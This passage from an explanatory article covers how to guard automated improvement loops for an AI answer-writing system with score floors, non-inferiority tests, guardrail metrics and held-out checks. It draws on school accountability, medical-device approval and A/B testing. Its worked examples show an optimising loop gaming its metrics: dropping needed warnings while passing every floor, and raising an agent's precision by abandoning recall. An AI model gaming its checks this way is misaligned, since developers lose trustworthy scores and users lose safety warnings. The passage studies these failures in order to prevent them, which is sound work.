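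After both reforms, pupils in the middle of the range scored noticeably higher in reading and mathematics, but the weakest pupils did not, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the pass mark influences how teachers divide their time between pupils of different ability. They inferred this from the scores and didn't observe lessons, but the pattern is what we would expect if teachers responded to the incentive, and it appeared after two separate reforms.

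The floors for particular groups couldn't prevent this, because they also counted how many pupils passed. A school could meet the floor for poor pupils by helping those just below the pass mark and ignoring those far below it. A limit on the share of answers that score below 50 for accuracy would likewise push an improvement loop toward fixing answers just below 50 and neglecting the worst ones.

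National results were more encouraging than Chicago's. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) compared states that already held schools accountable for test results with states that first did so under the law. By 2007 the law had raised mathematics scores in fourth grade, when pupils are nine or ten, by 0.23 standard deviations, and low scorers gained too. Fourth-grade reading scores did not improve. The scores came from a national test with no consequences for schools, so coaching for the state test is unlikely to explain the gains. States chose their own pass marks, and where the mark was low, many of the weakest pupils were close to it. This may be why they benefited more in some places than in Chicago.

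## Where should a floor be set, and how is a breach told from noise?

CMS's safety floor depends on how a hospital ranks among its peers. The NHS's four-hour target was an absolute level, the same for every hospital. The answer-writing system's accuracy floor of 78 is based on a reference version, and lies 2 points below the score of the version the developers already had.

### Three bases for a floor

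An absolute floor suits a component with a known level below which the result is unfit for use. If pharmacists would stop relying on a system once more than 1% of its answers about doses were wrong, the floor is 99%, whatever the current version scores. Finding that level requires evidence from outside the score. No version will meet a floor that is too high, while a floor that is too low has no effect until much of the quality is gone. An accuracy floor of 60, for example, would let the loop trade away 20 points. The level also applies only to one judge's scale, as the farming advice example showed.

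Developers who don't know what score is good enough can set floors relative to a version they already accept. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, do this for medical software that keeps learning from new data. They consider an update acceptable if no performance measure falls by more than a set margin and at least one improves. One of their examples, ContaCT, searches brain scans for blocked arteries. It detected 87% of blockages and correctly cleared 89% of the other scans. With a margin of 2 points on each figure, an update that reached 90% and 88% would be acceptable, but one that reached 95% and 84% would not.

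That second update might still be worth accepting, since a missed stroke usually does more harm than a false alarm. The margin needs to be large enough to allow such trades but small enough to block updates that do real harm. A floor of this kind also carries over the faults of its reference version, such as the untrained model's weakness in the mathematics experiment.

Setting a floor by rank among peers avoids having to choose a minimum score, but it doesn't guarantee one. If a loop produces ten candidate versions and discards the three with the lowest accuracy, it keeps seven even when all ten have fallen from 80 to about 70, and it discards three good ones when all ten have risen to about 90. Discarding more versions would lose more good ones when most are good, while discarding fewer would keep more bad ones when most are bad.

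### How often does an unchanged version fail?

A floor applies to measured scores, which contain error. Suppose the developers allow no component to score lower than in the reference version, and then test a version that is identical to it. Each component has an even chance of a lower reading the second time. With four independent components, the chance that none of them reads lower is

0.5⁴ = 0.0625

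The identical version therefore passes only about 6% of the time, so the loop would reject nearly every harmless edit. If the errors rise and fall together, the chance of passing is higher, but it can't exceed 50%.

A margin makes false alarms rarer. If the margin is wide enough that 95% of unchanged versions pass each floor, 0.95⁴ = 81% pass all four. For 95% to pass all four, 98.7% would have to pass each one.

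These margins can be large. If each reading has an error of 5 points, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and a floor that passes 95% of unchanged versions needs a margin of 1.645 × 7.1 = 11.6 points. The edit that halved the answers lowered accuracy by 6 points and would pass such a floor 79% of the time. A 2-point margin would be much stricter, but an unchanged version would pass a single floor only 61% of the time and all four floors only 14% of the time.

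Developers can measure the noise by comparing a version with itself. Companies that run A/B tests, which divide users at random between two versions of a product, do this with A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, recommend running them regularly. At a 95% confidence level, about 5% of A/A tests should show a significant difference, and a much higher share indicates a fault in the set-up. In an improvement loop, developers can similarly score the same version several times on different questions and measure how much each component varies.

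### Non-inferiority tests

The 11.6-point margin depends on how little data there was, although the amount of data has nothing to do with how much accuracy users can afford to lose. A non-inferiority test separates the two. The developers first decide on the largest loss they will tolerate, which becomes the margin. The test then assumes that the new version has lost at least that much, and passes it only if the data make this implausible. With the usual error rate of 5%, a version passes if

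measured change − 1.645 × standard error > −margin

An inferiority test assumes that the new version is no worse and blocks it only if the data make that implausible. The floor with the 11.6-point margin was in effect an inferiority test, since it blocked only falls too large to be noise.

Suppose the accuracy marks of single answers have a standard deviation σ of 25 points, so that a test with 25 questions has an error of 5 points. The number of questions that each version has to answer in a non-inferiority test is

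n = 2σ² × (z₁ + z₂)² / margin²

Here z₁ is 1.645, so a version that has lost the full margin has at most a 5% chance of passing. An unchanged version passes 80% of the time if z₂ is 0.84 and 95% of the time if z₂ is 1.645.

| Margin in points | Questions if 80% of unchanged versions should pass | Questions if 95% should pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,700 | 13,500 |
| 2 | 1,930 | 3,380 |
| 5 | 310 | 540 |
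| 10 | 77 | 135 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. The same rule applies to website experiments that look for small effects. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) report in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* that single experiments at Bing, Google and LinkedIn commonly involve more than a million users.

An improvement loop needs fewer questions if it gives both versions the same ones, because hard questions then lower both scores. If the two versions' marks on the same question have a correlation of 0.8, the test needs a fifth as many, or about 680 instead of 3,380.

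With too little data, the result depends largely on the choice of test. The next table shows how often versions pass an accuracy floor with a margin of 2 points. The inferiority test does not use the margin.

| True change in accuracy | Inferiority test, 25 questions | Non-inferiority test, 25 questions | Either test, 3,380 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 9% | 95% |
| −2 | 91% | 5% | 5% |
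| −6 | 79% | 1% | under 0.1% |

With 25 questions, the inferiority test passes almost every version, while the non-inferiority test passes almost none. With 3,380 questions, both tests block a version if its measured accuracy falls by more than 1 point. Even then, a version whose true accuracy has fallen by 1 point passes half the time.

A small test that finds no significant loss is weak evidence that nothing was lost. According to InfoQ (2025), Spotify counts a neutral result as something learned only if the experiment had enough data to detect an effect. Otherwise, it classifies the experiment as unpowered.

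### Guardrail metrics in online experiments

In A/B testing, a guardrail metric is a measure that a change should not harm. Kohavi and colleagues distinguish guardrails that protect the business from those that check the experiment itself, for instance by testing whether the two groups of users have the planned sizes.

A guardrail can lead to a better change as well as block a bad one. Kohavi and Longbotham describe an experiment in which Bing added links to advertisements, pointing to particular parts of the advertiser's site. Bing wanted more revenue per user without a loss in key measures of user engagement. Revenue rose, but engagement fell and pages loaded more slowly, probably because the advertisements took up more space. When Bing showed fewer advertisements per search to compensate, the effect on users was neutral and revenue still rose by tens of millions of dollars a year.

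Spotify has published its complete rule for such decisions. As Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain, it recommends releasing a change only if four conditions hold:

- At least one success metric, a measure that the change should raise, has significantly improved.
- Every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test with its own margin.
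- No success metric, guardrail or other monitored metric has significantly deteriorated.
- No check of the experiment's quality has failed.

In Spotify's example, the change is meant to increase the minutes of music people play. Podcast minutes are a guardrail, so that music can't gain at the expense of podcasts. Spotify also monitors the share of users whose app crashes.

Every additional guardrail gives a good change another chance to fail by bad luck. If a harmless change passes each of ten independent guardrails 80% of the time, it passes all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by dividing the acceptable risk of blocking a good change by the number of guardrails plus one for the success metric. Suppose brevity has to improve in the answer-writing system while floors protect accuracy, completeness and clarity. If at most 20% of good edits may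 be blocked, each of the four tests may fail a good edit at most 5% of the time. Testing accuracy at a margin of 2 points then takes the larger number of questions, 3,380.

The guardrail tests don't need a stricter error rate as their number grows, because a change has to pass all of them. If each test has a 5% error rate, a change that truly harms one guardrail metric passes that metric's test at most 5% of the time, so it passes the full set no more often than that. Spotify does divide the 5% among success metrics, because a useless change tested on ten of them has ten chances to look good.

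Schultzberg (2026) gives another, less convincing reason in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*. He argues that if a success metric has truly improved, releasing the change is correct even if a guardrail passed by mistake. But the guardrail is there to stop a change that truly increases music listening and reduces podcast listening by more than the margin.

The same paper applies the rule's first two conditions to 1,296 Spotify experiments, which had a median of two success metrics and four guardrails. About 23% of the comparisons qualified for release. This doesn't measure how many releases the guardrails blocked, because many of the remaining comparisons may not have improved anything.

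Spotify advises teams new to guardrails to begin with inferiority tests, which don't require them to choose a margin. According to Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, these tests don't increase the required sample size either. They are easy to adopt, but on a small sample they have the weakness shown in the table. Spotify also sets compulsory guardrails for parts of its app that many teams share, so no team can leave them out by accident. One such part is the mobile home screen, where 58 teams ran 520 experiments in 2025.

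An experiment large enough for one guardrail may be too small for another. Kohavi and Longbotham give the example of a two-week test with 100,000 users that can detect a 1% change in one metric but no change smaller than 3% in another. Sessions per user, which Bing treated as its key measure of satisfaction, needs more users than most metrics, and running the test longer doesn't make this metric more sensitive. Developers of a composite should likewise work out separately how many questions each component needs.

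### Drift from a renewed margin

A margin limits the total loss only if the reference version stays the same. In the earlier example of a no-regression floor, each new version was compared with the last accepted one, so a 2-point margin let accuracy fall by 20 points in ten rounds without a breach in any single comparison. With exact scores, a fixed reference would have limited the loss to 2 points.

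Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep, because each drug in a series can be slightly worse than the one before and still pass its trial. Feng and colleagues simulated it for updates to medical software. They considered two policies, testing each update against the version in use or against the first approved version. Neither guarantees a limit on how often bad updates get through, and in their simulations bio-creep occurred regularly under policies without such a guarantee.

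A fixed reference isn't enough because the tests are sometimes wrong. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a version that has lost the full margin, and a loop proposes 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Feng and colleagues designed policies that control errors over the whole series of tests. In the simulations, these policies reduced bio-creep without blocking many more good updates. However, the simulated patient population stayed the same, and a hospital's may not.

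A fixed reference also leaves later improvements unprotected. If accuracy rises to 90, a floor of 78 allows a loss of 12 points. *Scored Improvement Loops with Codex CLI* suggests an automated check that "fails the job if scores regress below a floor" and describes it as a ratchet. It only works as a ratchet if the floor rises with accuracy and never comes down. Developers should raise the floor only after a fresh measurement, because the highest of many readings is probably a lucky one. They should also reserve the ratchet for components they don't want to trade. If brevity has a ratchet and reaches 80, the loop can never again add more than a few words to make an answer more complete.

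### The revised loop

With floors and tests in place, one round of the improvement loop has six steps:

1. Measure the current version again on new questions, so that an unlucky reading doesn't determine the target.
2. Choose the component for which weight multiplied by expected gain is highest. This may or may not be the one with the lowest score.
3. Make one change.
4. Test every floor against the fixed reference version, including the floors of components that the change shouldn't affect. Both versions answer the same questions.
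5. Check a held-out measure, which the part of the loop that proposes changes never sees.
6. Keep the change if the composite has risen, every floor has passed and the held-out measure hasn't fallen by more than a margin set in advance. Otherwise go back to the last accepted version.

Suppose the developers of the answer-writing system use 680 shared questions and the original version as the reference. They allow a loss of 2 points for accuracy and 5 each for completeness and clarity. Accuracy then passes if its measured fall is less than 1 point. The held-out measure is a separate set of 100 questions whose answers all need a warning, for example about two drugs that people shouldn't combine. The developers count how many answers include it, and allow the count to fall by at most 5 from the original version's. The new measurement confirms the original scores, brevity is still the best target,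 and the loop tries three changes:

| Version | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity | Brevity | Composite | Needed warnings given | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 75 | 70 | 40 | 69.0 | 90 of 100 | |
| Halve every answer | 74 | 60 | 72 | 80 | 72.0 | Not checked | Revert |
| Leave out warnings and exceptions | 79.5 | 74 | 75 | 64 | 74.4 | 40 of 100 | Revert |
| Leave out repetition | 80 | 74 | 72 | 58 | 72.8 | 89 of 100 | Keep |

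The first change breaches the floors for accuracy and completeness. The second passes every floor and has the highest composite, but its answers omit most of the warnings that readers need. Accuracy hardly reflects this, because only one ordinary question in 20 calls for a warning. The change removes the warning from half of those answers and lowers the accuracy of each by 20 points, so average accuracy falls by only 0.5 points. Testing more questions wouldn't have exposed the problem, since a loss of 0.5 is well within the margin. The third change removes only repetition. It passes every floor, and its count of warnings is only 1 lower, which is within the margin. Its composite is higher than that of the halved answers, with no loss of accuracy.

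The held-out measure worked here because someone had thought to measure warnings, and it would not have revealed a condescending tone. The developers could now make warnings a fifth component with its own floor, but the loop would optimise against it, and they would need a different held-out measure.

A held-out measure also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the loop proposes hundreds of changes and keeps those that pass, some will have passed by luck. *Machine learning for medical imaging* recommends hidden test data to guard against this, and suggests comparing any improvement with the variation caused by arbitrary choices, such as the data sample. Developers can replace the held-out questions regularly and reserve another set for a single test at the end.

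*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar separation into a test of AI agents that try to improve another model by writing its training data. The agents choose their best version using scores they see during the search, and that version is scored on the official test only afterwards. The results also show why a loop should be able to return to an earlier version. Of the searches that continued after their best score, 78% ended with a lower one. The rest matched their best, since by definition none could end higher.

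Some losses appear only after every test in the loop has ended. Kohavi, Tang and colleagues describe how companies make decisions from early indicators but also run a holdout experiment to check whether long-term measures, such as how many paying customers stay, turn out differently.

### A trial with a floor on recall

Few trials of improvement loops with a floor have been published. *Can Claude Code in a loop improve a production enterprise AI agent*, a post by the blogger jeremytian, reports one on an AI agent already in use at a company. Three automatic optimisers tried to raise the agent's precision, the share of its findings that are correct, while a floor protected its recall, the share of all correct findings that it makes. Without such a floor, an agent can raise its precision by reporting only the cases it is surest of. If there are 100 correct findings and it reports only the ten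 most obvious, its precision is 100% but its recall is only 10%.

| Optimiser | Precision |
|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 0.734 |
| Claude Code in a loop | 0.818 |
| AutoResearch | 0.843 |
| AutoAgent | 0.877 |

The experiment cost about $67,000, and all three optimisers found their best version early. The post doesn't give the agent's recall before or after, or the level of the floor, so readers can't tell how much recall the optimisers gave up or whether the floor ever blocked a change. Without the number of test cases, they also can't tell whether the differences between the optimisers are larger than the noise.

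jeremytian's team has a commercial interest in the result, since it works on optimising agents and went on to optimise this one. The post concludes that simple loops find the easy improvements and then stall, and that further progress takes more elaborate methods, which are the team's speciality.
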